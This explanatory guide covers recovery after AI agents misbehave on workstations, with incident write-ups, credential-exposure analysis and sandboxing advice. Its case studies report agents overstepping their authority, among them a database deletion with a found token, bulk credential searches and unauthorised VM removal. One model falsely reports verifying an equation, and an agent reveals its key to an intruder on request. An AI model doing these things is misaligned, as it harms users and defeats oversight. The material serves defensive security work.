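# Recovering after an AI agent misbehaves on a workstation

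## What recovery means when an AI agent has used a workstation

Recovery means returning a system to an acceptable state after something has gone wrong. When an AI agent has misbehaved on a person's computer, recovery covers the files and databases the agent changed, the online accounts it acted in, and the passwords and keys it may have copied. The owner can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't take back a password that has left the machine, only change it so that the copy no longer works.

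An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps and ordinary software carries them out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a task, makes a plan and calls tools. Some tools only retrieve information, such as the text of a file or web page, while others write files, send e-mail or run commands. Coding agents work in a programmer's editor and file system. Computer-use agents operate the graphical interface, which gives them broad access to the applications on the machine.

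How much damage an agent can do also depends on what a person still checks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding agents into six levels, L0 to L5. Up to L2, the agent only proposes text, and a person accepts or rejects it. At L3, it runs commands and installs software under supervision, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine and the services connected to it. At L4, the person reviews only the finished result, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone sees it. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same product may run at L2 for one task and at L4 for the next.

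### Ambient authority

An agent that a user starts from a terminal runs as that user by default. The operating system checks whether the account may open a file and doesn't distinguish between the account's owner and a program the owner has started. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without having selected it. They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open for the right person. Similarly, a Unix program presents no credential when it asks to open a file.

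Most systems attach to each file a list of who may use it, and somebody has to keep those lists current. Miller and colleagues explain that because processes start and stop all the time, such systems map them to a small, stable set of identities, usually user accounts. This is tolerable for a text editor, whose programmers fixed its behaviour in advance. But an agent chooses its actions at run time, partly based on text it has just read, and could use any of the account's rights. It can also become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone manipulates into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

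grith's *Zero Ambient Authority*, a post by a company that sells a security proxy for coding agents, spells out the consequence: the agent can read every file the user can read and reach every network address the machine can reach. The company has an interest in saying so, but for an agent without a sandbox the claim follows from the way operating systems assign rights. Phones work differently, since an app has to declare its permissions and the user grants them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents' tools and notes that fine-grained permission control is still uncommon. IronClaw, one of the agent systems it discusses, has four coarse permissions.

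### The credentials within reach

A credential is a password, key, token or session cookie that proves the right to use a service. A workstation in ordinary use holds many credentials, some of which are easier for an agent to reach than others.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Developers often keep access tokens in them, so an agent launched from the same terminal has those tokens without opening any files. Configuration files, such as a project's settings or a package manager's stored login, also hold tokens, frequently as plain text. SSH keys, which give access to remote servers and code repositories, are normally in a folder in the user's home directory. A passphrase may protect the key file, but many people unlock the key once a day and leave it with a helper program, which other processes in the account can then use to log in.

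Command-line tools for cloud services save a session after the user logs in, and later commands use it without another login. If the user is an administrator, one of these commands can delete a database that was never on the workstation. Session cookies in the browser record that the user has logged in, so anyone with a valid one can often skip both the password and the second factor. Some browsers encrypt their stored cookies, which makes them harder for a program to copy. Encryption doesn't protect against an agent that operates the open browser, because the browser sends the cookies automatically.

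Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds a copy. Because of them, an agent's blast radius (everything it could read, change or destroy with its access) usually extends well beyond the computer it runs on.

### Why agents take dangerous actions

Four causes appear in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account by the company's engineers of a permission system for its coding agent:

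- Overeager behaviour: the agent works toward the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges the blast radius, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent follows them in place of the user's.
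- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

The engineers had examples of the first two from internal testing and reported that they did not see the last in practice. Their account covers one company's observations from the period of the Claude 4.6 models, which newer models have since overtaken.

Anthropic points out that a permission system responds to all four causes in the same way, by blocking the action. The argument also applies to recovery, and is if anything stronger there, because the person who discovers the damage seldom knows the cause. Overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, and Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its automatic checker reads so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot influence the decision. A copied token opens the same account regardless of why it was copied. The person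 in charge can therefore stop the agent, preserve the session record and revoke the exposed credentials (make them stop working) before working out why any of it happened. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) gives the general rule for servers, that recovery mechanisms should assume as little as possible about the failure.

The cause matters later. After a prompt injection, an outsider may have the secret, and the page that contained the injection can hijack the next session too. If misalignment is a serious possibility, letting the same agent clean up would be unwise. But in the worst case an attacker has a working token, and waiting for a diagnosis before revoking anything gives them more time to use it.

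### How far a credential got

Four exposure levels describe what happened to a credential during a session:

- Readable: the agent could have opened it. An SSH key lay in the home directory while the agent corrected a web page and never looked there.
- Read: the value entered the agent's working text. In one of Anthropic's examples an agent met a login error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.
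- Sent: a copy left the machine. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a company computing cluster.
- Used: somebody or something acted with it. An agent finds a token meant for another task and completes its own step with it.

The distinction between "read" and "sent" needs a convention because many agents rely on a model that runs on its provider's servers, and whatever the agent reads goes to the provider as part of the conversation. Strictly speaking, every secret such an agent reads has left the machine. It is more useful to count the provider's copy, along with any transcript on the local disk, as "read", and to keep "sent" for transfers to anyone else. The provider's copy still belongs in the incident notes because the provider's retention terms determine how long it persists.

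The levels don't always follow in order, either. An agent can use an SSH key through the helper program, or a cookie through the browser, without reading the value. A shell command can insert a token from an environment variable into a request without displaying it. In these cases, searching the transcript for the secret's text would find nothing, though the service the agent connected to may have a record of the use.

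### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or program doing the recovery must be able to write it back without anyone else's intervention, and no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a saved earlier version can meet all three. An audit log, which records who did what and when, may meet only the first.

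Compensation is a further action that produces an acceptable substitute for the original state. In database research, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, with compensating transactions to amend the result if the sequence stopped partway. A compensated state differs from the original, and somebody has to accept the difference. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server that an administrator could wind back, repair and run forward again. When the repair altered messages that people had already read, it could not change what they remembered, so the server put a note in their mailboxes to explain the change.

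An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it or compensate for it. The standard example is the disclosure of private data. Brown and Patterson explicitly excluded "unsending e-mail" from their project.

Waghmare and Sufi add a class between compensation and irreversibility for effects whose recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort. They put changes to access and credentials in this class. Effects are hard to classify in practice. Their draft register covers 536 tools that agents can call, and it labels 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change, which is the third condition for restoration.

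A stolen secret involves all three notions. Suppose an agent reads a cloud token at 10:00 and sends it to an outside address at 10:05, and the owner revokes it at 11:00. Restoring a backup cannot undo the reading or the sending, because a copy of the token is now outside the workstation. The owner compensates by rotating the token, which means issuing a new one, moving every legitimate user to it and revoking the old one. After that, the service no longer accepts the stolen copy. If someone used the token at 10:30 to download customer records, rotation does not undo the download.

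Access can also survive rotation. A person or agent who held the token at 10:30 might have created a second key or scheduled a job, and either may keep working until someone finds and removes it. Encryption keys are harder still, because a new key protects only data encrypted from then on. Anyone who copied both the old key and the old encrypted files can still read those files.

### Designing for repair, and where the reasoning stops

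The case for preparing in advance comes from research on server failures around 2001. Patterson, Brown and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford developed an approach that they named in the title of a joint report, *Recovery Oriented Computing*. The approach assumed that hardware, software and people would keep failing in ways that designers do not foresee. Brown and Patterson cited a study of Tandem computers in the mid-1980s, which were designed to keep running despite faults, in which administrators' errors accounted for 42% of failures.

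Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, gives the formula behind the approach:

Availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. In his example, a disk system fails on average after 55,555 hours and takes 24 hours to repair, so its availability is 55,555 / 55,579, or about 99.96%. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so cutting the repair to 12 hours or doubling the time to failure to 111,110 hours raises it by the same amount, to about 99.98%.

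Another advantage of repair time is that people can measure it, as Fox pointed out in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*. Disk makers of the time quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which takes many system-years of operation to check, while a repair that lasts hours can be timed in a day. Likewise, it is difficult to establish that an agent oversteps only once in ten thousand sessions, and the gates that should stop it miss some actions (Anthropic's missed 17% of the overeager actions in a small test set). But a workstation's owner can find out how long it takes to replace every key on it by replacing them. Brown and Patterson wanted operators to rehearse repairs in realistic "fire drills" because recovery procedures that nobody practices are often faulty.

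The formula counts only time out of service. Fox observed that eBay's 280-minute outage in April 2002 reduced availability as much as one six-minute outage a week would have, although the short outages would have affected far fewer users. The formula also assumes that each failure ends in a repair, so it fails when effects are irreversible. For example, a service can be fully available an hour after an agent has published its customers' medical records.

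A rough sum makes the difference visible. Let N be the number of incidents a year, R the hours each repair takes, c the cost of each hour, p the share of incidents with an irreversible effect and D the loss from such an effect. The expected yearly loss is then

N × (c × R + p × D)

In an invented example, ten incidents each take four hours to repair at $100 an hour and carry a 5% chance of an irreversible $50,000 loss, for a total expected cost of $29,000. Halving the repair time reduces the total to $27,000, while halving the number of incidents reduces it to $14,500. Rarer failure and faster repair are no longer interchangeable, because faster repair does not reduce the expected irreversible loss per incident, p × D.

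A fast response can still lower p in one situation, when time passes between the theft of a credential and its misuse. A token that an agent posts publicly does no harm if its owner revokes it before anyone tries it. The owner may have hours to do so or no time at all. An agent can find a token and use it within seconds, before anyone can respond, and the loss then depends on how often the agent oversteps and what the token allowed it to do.

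## What recorded incidents show

In April 2026 an AI agent found a token and used it to delete a company's main database in about nine seconds. The company got its data back two days later. Few incidents are this fully documented in public. AI developers describe how their own agents overstepped but usually don't say how the damage was repaired. The security companies that report incidents tend to sell a remedy for them.

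### PocketOS: a deleted database

The company was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

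To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to the service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using.

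PocketOS's project rules told the agent not to take destructive steps unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent was overeager in using a token it had found, and if its own explanation is accurate, it also made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect.

In a later account, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) wrote that the agent found a different key, one for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and that after deleting the database it searched for the backups and deleted those too. The founder and the host, Railway, both contradict this. Abdelwahab, who gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, likewise described a Railway token on the user's machine. He and Crane reproduce the same request,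 which removed the volume and its backups in one step. Smith drew on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells protection for machine credentials, and argued that the company's product could have flagged the AWS key. The difference affects the repair, because someone who believed Smith's version would replace an Amazon key without revoking the token the agent had used.

Crane complained that Railway offered no tokens with a narrower scope. Abdelwahab, answering for Railway, said that it did, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token produced one with access to the whole account.

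Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday rebuilding its customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails, while people arrived at rental counters that had no record of them. The payment system kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were no longer in the database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

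Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement that Railway had recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that Crane and Cooper both confirmed the restoration, and that it took 30 minutes once the two had made contact. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and the data was restored on Sunday. Most of that time was apparently spent reaching someone who could restore the data, so a rehearsal that timed only the restoration would have missed most of the delay.

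The restoration was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. However, PocketOS could not have counted on a restoration. Another customer's volume had disappeared eleven days earlier, and in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a Railway employee told that customer that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions in the dashboard.

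In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on the forum, a customer who had deleted tables inside a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway had a snapshot of, and that a command run inside the database was a very different case. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, and it's hard to know how much the attention helped him. Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, and it now also delays deleting backups.

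In the end PocketOS seems to have lost little or no data, but it could not recover the weekend's work or undo the disruption at the rental counters. Presumably somebody also had to merge the bookings made on the three-month-old copy with the restored database, though Abdelwahab doesn't describe this step. Neither he nor Crane mentions revoking the token, although the agent had read and used it.

### METR: a key that an intruder asked for

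PocketOS knew about its loss within minutes, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took about three weeks to notice that someone else was using one of its keys (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher ran agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written the code from plain-language instructions. It required a Google login, but a bug silently disabled the login check, and for several days in March 2026 anyone on the internet could open the dashboard. An intruder found it, and METR suspects they did so by searching lists of newly registered websites for names related to language models or agents. The intruder then got the API key that an agent used to access its model by telling the agent to reveal it.

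The agent followed an intruder's instructions, which doesn't quite fit any of the four causes in Anthropic's list. It did not go beyond those instructions, and nobody had planted a command in a web page for it to find. A refusal might not have helped much, because the intruder also added an SSH key to the server to keep access, and someone with that much control can usually read a stored API key directly.

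Over the three weeks, the intruder used credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't lose that sum in cash because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. The free credits also help explain the delay, since no bill arrived and nobody could set a spending limit on the key. METR adds that its staff were accustomed to very heavy use and spurious error messages during evaluations. Its internal dashboard also didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a rate limit.

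Once the staff realised that the increase did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They then:

- revoked all of the researcher's access
- stopped the server and copied its disk for analysis
- replaced every credential that had been on it
- copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop
- told the AI company whose credits the intruder had used.

Replacing only the stolen API key would not have been enough, because the intruder could have used the SSH key to log in to the same server and take the new one.

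METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and carried out its own assessment. METR concluded that the intruder had compromised only the one API key. The researcher had no access to confidential data or unreleased models, which limited the damage however long the theft went unnoticed. METR doesn't say how long the clean-up took. Afterwards it added spending alerts to its keys where it could, shortened the life of its credentials and restricted their use on private machines.

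### A missing configuration file

An agent can also expose credentials without anybody using them. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, November 2026) describes such a case. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. It then collected all the variables on the PC, presumably its environment variables, and leaked live passwords, including some for production systems, and tokens for human-resources software. The assistant had read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

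The research appears to come from NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses. TechRadar tags Udinmwen's article with the names of the company and its product AI Scout.

These credentials reached at least the "read" level. "Leaked" could mean only that the passwords entered the assistant's conversation, or that the assistant also sent them to a third party, which would leave their owner far less time to act. In either case, the owner needs the transcripts of all ten sessions, because the session where the leak was noticed may contain only some of the passwords. The assistant's confession is a useful lead but can't replace the transcripts, since a model may have no memory of what it read in an earlier session.

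### Incidents inside AI companies

AI companies also track what agents do for their own employees. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. It presumably used the login that the user's tools already had. The log also includes a case in which an agent uploaded a GitHub token to a computing cluster, and one in which an agent attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database.

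Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. It mentioned them to explain why it built a preventive tool, and it gives no dates, recovery times or losses. Some of the actions in its records may have done no harm. Anthropic took the 52 overeager actions in its test set from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

The likely repairs differ. A colleague who still had the deleted branches could restore them by uploading them again. The engineer would have to replace the token. The word "attempting" leaves open whether the migrations changed the database.

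OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes similar behaviour by the model GPT-5.6 Sol during internal use at the company. A user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines. When the agent did not find their names in the one part of the system it searched, it picked three other machines without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are folders of code that someone is working on. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected. Version control does not record uncommitted work, so without a separate backup that work was probably gone for good.

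In a very similar case from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Both users had given permission, but for a different target. Anyone cleaning up after such a session therefore has to go through the commands the agent ran, because the user's instruction isn't enough to work out what to check.

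In another of OpenAI's cases, a user had asked an agent to keep work running, but a job on a remote machine could not read its files in the cloud. The agent searched hidden credential stores on the local computer, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. If other people can use that machine, the user would have to replace the tokens as well as delete the copied files.

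OpenAI took these descriptions from an automated monitor's summaries, which end before any repair. The company saw serious cases more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the previous model, though still rarely. It counted behavior as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. In another summary, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. An agent's report that it has restored something is therefore worth checking.

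Smith's article also includes a story from Archit Lohokare, AppViewX's chief executive, about an agent that was asked to create a sample database for testing. The agent found an SSH key, logged in to a remote server and copied real production data, including personal information, into a test database that anyone on the team could see. Lohokare named neither the company nor the date, and the article misdescribes the PocketOS key, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

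### Hugging Face: reconstructing a larger intrusion

A much larger clean-up followed an intrusion in July 2026 that did not start on a workstation. While taking a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Girard, in *Agents*, gives the extent of the compromise as roughly 17,600 actions, 136 production keys, and pods (groups of running programs) across eleven machines. Those figures indicate how much Hugging Face had to trace, replace, and rebuild or check, but not how it did so or how long it took.

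OpenAI held part of the evidence, the agents' transcripts. METR (2026), in an investigation unconnected with its own stolen key, read transcripts on OpenAI's premises from 29 July. It had planned to stay for two days and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits. A victim's own logs can record which requests arrived, but the transcripts may also show what the agents had found out and what they planned to do next. The owner of a workstation can usually get at the transcripts more easily than Hugging Face could, because many coding agents keep them on the local disk.

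### Common triggers and outcomes

Several of these incidents began when an agent ran into an access problem. PocketOS's agent hit a mismatched credential, the coding assistant in TechRadar's report lacked a configuration file, OpenAI's agent had a job that could not read its files, and another agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error. All four then searched for credentials or read them in bulk. An investigator with a long transcript can start with the access errors and read on. Nobody knows how often such errors lead to trouble, because sessions in which the agent stopped and asked go unreported.

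For each incident outside security testing, the table lists the highest exposure level a credential reached and the outcome of the repair. "Existing access" means the agent probably used a login it already had.

| Incident | Exposure level | Restored | Compensated | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, production database | Used | The database, after about two days | Bookings, which staff rebuilt by hand in the meantime | A weekend of work and normal service |
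| METR, API key | Used | Nothing to restore | The key and all others on the server, by replacement | Free credits worth about $600,000 |
| Coding assistant, missing configuration file | Read, possibly sent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, remote branches | Used (existing access) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, GitHub token | Sent | Not possible | Not reported | Not reported |
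| Anthropic, production migrations | Used (existing access), if the attempt got through | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, virtual machines | Used (existing access) | Not reported | Not reported | Possibly uncommitted work on one machine |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cached tokens | Used | Not possible | Not reported | Not reported |
| AppViewX's example, SSH key | Used | Not possible once colleagues had seen the data | Not reported | Privacy of any personal data that colleagues saw |

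## Limiting what an agent can reach

If the token that PocketOS's agent found had covered only web domains, as the company believed, the request to delete the database would have failed. Anyone who runs an agent can look for overly broad tokens beforehand, in five steps:

1. List the credentials on the machine.
2. Trace what each one opens, including further credentials.
3. Remove those the task does not need.
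4. Isolate the agent from the rest.
5. Give the agent an identity of its own at the services it uses.

The list of what an agent can reach has to come from the machine, not from the agent's instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that someone who lists only the tools named in the prompt will miss whatever the agent gets from its environment.

### Listing the credentials

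GitGuardian (2026) lists the usual places where credentials are stored: .env files, which hold a project's settings; the folders of cloud tools; the shell's command history; and configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The owner should also check the SSH folder, the browser's logged-in sessions and the terminal's environment variables. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an audit of three agents, found that every tool, sub-agent and MCP server an agent starts inherits the agent's credentials.

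The agent's own login to its model provider is easy to overlook. Until Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code, a malicious repository could make the program send the user's API key to an attacker before the user agreed to trust the repository.

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through compromised JavaScript packages, collected the secrets on each infected computer and published them on GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection and so benefits from reporting large numbers, found 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 machines. When GitGuardian tested them, 3,760 still worked, and more had probably worked when the worm took them.

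These figures don't describe a typical laptop. By GitGuardian's count, 59% of the machines were build servers, which compile and test code automatically. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, from the security company Wiz, put only 23% of the infections on developers' machines. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100. Since 33,185 secrets come to fewer than five per machine, many machines must have held copies of the same ones. Deleting a secret from one computer therefore often leaves a copy on another.

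GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. Connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which usually include the password, made up 14%. Popular setup guides are part of the cause, because GitGuardian found that they often instruct users to put keys directly into these files. The count covers only published files, and the number of secrets in files on private machines is unknown.

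### Tracing what each credential opens

An invented laptop shows why the list is not enough. It belongs to a developer at a company that runs an online shop, and it holds seven credentials:

- a cloud key with production rights and no expiry date, in the cloud tool's settings file
- a GitHub token that can write to all the company's repositories, in an environment variable
- a package-registry token, with which the developer publishes the company's code library
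- an SSH key for the production server, which the developer unlocks every morning
- the production database password, in the project's .env file, which the shop, the billing service and the reporting service all use
- a one-hour cloud session for the test environment
- a logged-in mail session in the browser.

To trace a credential, the developer asks what its holder could do with it, then looks for more credentials in the places it opens. The arrows below mean "gives access to":

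```
cloud key         → production servers, database, backups → new cloud keys
GitHub token      → all repositories → build server → deployment key → production
registry token    → the published library → computers that install it
SSH key           → production server → database password → customer records
database password → customer records
cloud session     → test environment, for up to an hour
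mail session      → password-reset messages → other accounts
```

Four of the seven credentials lead to the customer records. If the developer deleted only the cloud key, which looks the most dangerous, three routes would remain. The longest goes through the build server, which installs a new version of the shop whenever somebody changes the main branch of the code. An agent with the GitHub token could change that branch to get its own code running in production, without ever seeing the deployment key.

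Some of the arrows depend on settings outside the laptop. For instance, the mail session gives access to few other accounts if those accounts require a second factor before a password reset. The developer has to check these settings at each service, so tracing takes longer than listing. Tracing is also the step most likely to reveal a surprise like PocketOS's token.

### Removing what the task does not need

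Suppose the agent's task is to fix a fault on the checkout page, run the tests and propose the change on GitHub. It needs read and write access to one repository and the use of a test database, but not access to production or the mail account, or permission to publish the library.

The developer can log out of the mail session, start the agent from a terminal without the usual environment variables, and replace the production password in the .env file with one for the test database. If nobody uses the cloud key any more, revoking it is better than deleting the key file, because other copies may exist.

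Removing too much of an agent's access can also cause problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses an account of a year of internal agent deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. For example, an agent that cannot see the production logs may guess at the cause of a fault. The developer could give it a read-only credential for the logs, provided they contain no customer data.

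The developer uses most of the remaining credentials for other work. Isolation keeps them on the laptop but out of the agent's reach. A list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute for isolation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

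### A separate user account

The simplest form of isolation is to run the agent under a second account on the same computer. Operating systems normally keep one user out of another's private files, so the agent can't open the developer's SSH folder or take over the developer's browser session. It can still use the network, read files that are open to every user, and contact local services that don't require a password.

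The main inconvenience is that both accounts need to write to the project folder, which tends to cause permission errors. The agent also needs its own tools and settings.

Running an agent under a separate account protects the user's secrets only if that account isn't given access to them. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs its commands under one of two dedicated accounts. Windows Firewall could not single out restricted commands while they ran as the real user, so the team created one account with network access and another without. Setting them up requires administrator rights. But Codex is supposed to read whatever its user can read, so the setup also gives both accounts read access to the user's profile folder, which usually contains SSH keys and tool settings. This design limits what Codex can write and where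 it can connect, but the user has to hide secrets separately.

### An operating-system sandbox

A sandbox restricts a program without giving it another account, and any program it starts inherits the restrictions. On macOS, agents use Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted files and connections. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a process can open, and seccomp limits the requests it can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes using Landlock and seccomp together. OpenAI's later documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, lists the default as seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the file system.

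By default, Codex can change files only in the current project and has no network access. That would block many deletions and most attempts to send a secret off the machine. But Codex can still read files almost anywhere on the machine. Users can name files that the sandbox should make unreadable, and the inventory from the first step can help them choose which ones.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, according to Anthropic, shell commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and there is no built-in list of credentials to protect. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, so a user who blocks the SSH folder in the sandbox needs a second rule for that tool. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that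 sandboxes the entire agent. An agent that operates the screen works on the real desktop, outside the command sandbox.

Some ordinary work fails inside Claude Code's sandbox:

- Docker, which runs containers, does not work.
- Plain SSH and most database programs cannot connect, because they don't use the proxy that checks network traffic.
- On macOS, git cannot reach a repository over SSH, and the command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may fail.

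Users can exempt a command from the limits on an agent. The command then runs with the user's full access and the command's own stored logins. The tools most likely to need an exemption are also those that reach databases, servers and cloud accounts. Exempting one specific command is safer than exempting a whole tool.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, and the agent may ask to retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Users can turn off both behaviours in the settings. Anthropic recommends checking that the sandbox works by asking the agent to run test commands, since commands the user types usually run outside it.

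### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and the network. The agent can't see anything in the developer's home folder unless someone mounts it in the container. This is more dependable than hiding files one by one, because it also hides credentials the developer forgot about.

The agent can still reach anything the developer puts in the container. That includes the login the agent needs for its model, and may include a .env file in the project folder. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's own credentials. A container also shares the laptop's kernel. Rashidi cites a now-fixed flaw in runc, a widely used program for running containers, that let a specially made container reach the host's files. He also describes a benchmark in which capable models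 found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately put into containers.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so breaking out requires a flaw in the software that runs the machine. The overhead can be small. Anthropic reports that Firecracker, a system for lightweight virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, but cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than every alternative. Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared isolation designs with permission systems on the same benchmark, so any ranking of the two has to be based mainly on how each one works.

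Containers and virtual machines both separate the agent from the developer's installed tools, desktop applications and logged-in sessions, which someone has to recreate inside them. Wiesen's team rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, partly because Codex needs to work on the user's actual files with the user's own tools. Software that itself uses Docker is awkward to run in a container. Giving the container access to the laptop's Docker connection solves this problem, but it effectively gives the agent control of the laptop.

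### A remote machine

The agent can also run on a rented server or in a provider's cloud, where it cannot reach the laptop's files or browser unless the developer copies them over or sets up a connection. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use secrets to install software, and the system removes those secrets before the agent starts. For Claude's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues a more limited credential inside it.

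A remote agent still has whatever rights its accounts give it, and the remote machine also needs protection, as METR's rented server did. Running an agent remotely works well for tasks that start from a repository and end in a proposed change, but much less well for work on unsaved local files, attached devices or the company's internal network.

With any of these boundaries, an agent that has network access can still send what it reads to any permitted address. Anthropic therefore advises against allowing broad domains such as github.com when the data is sensitive. Isolation also doesn't change what the model provider receives.

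### Credential brokers

An isolated agent may still need to call a service that requires a secret. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secret and makes the authenticated request for the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for agents in healthcare, which runs beside each agent's container. A typical call goes like this:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker at a local address, without the real secret.
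2. The broker checks the request against its rules, for example on permitted destinations, size and frequency.
3. The broker takes the secret from its own storage and adds it to the request, or uses it to sign the request.
4. The broker sends the request to the service over an encrypted connection.
5. The service checks the secret or signature, then decides whether that credential permits the action.
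6. The broker logs the call and returns the response to the agent.

Signing a request takes more work than adding a key. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires a signature that the sender calculates from the secret key and the contents of the request, so the signature no longer matches if the contents change. In Claude Code's version, the agent's tools sign with a placeholder. The broker recognises the placeholder, calculates a new signature with the real key and forwards the request. This fails for some kinds of request, including streaming uploads.

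Tools normally encrypt requests before sending them, so the broker has to decrypt each request, insert the secret and encrypt it again. The tools must therefore be set to trust the broker's certificate. Anthropic's alternative is a special tool that passes commands to a service outside the boundary, which logs in by itself.

The broker should insert each secret only into requests for the service it belongs to. Otherwise an agent could send a secret's placeholder to an address that someone else controls, and the broker would deliver the real value there. The broker also has to run outside the agent's container or account, so that the agent cannot read the broker's storage.

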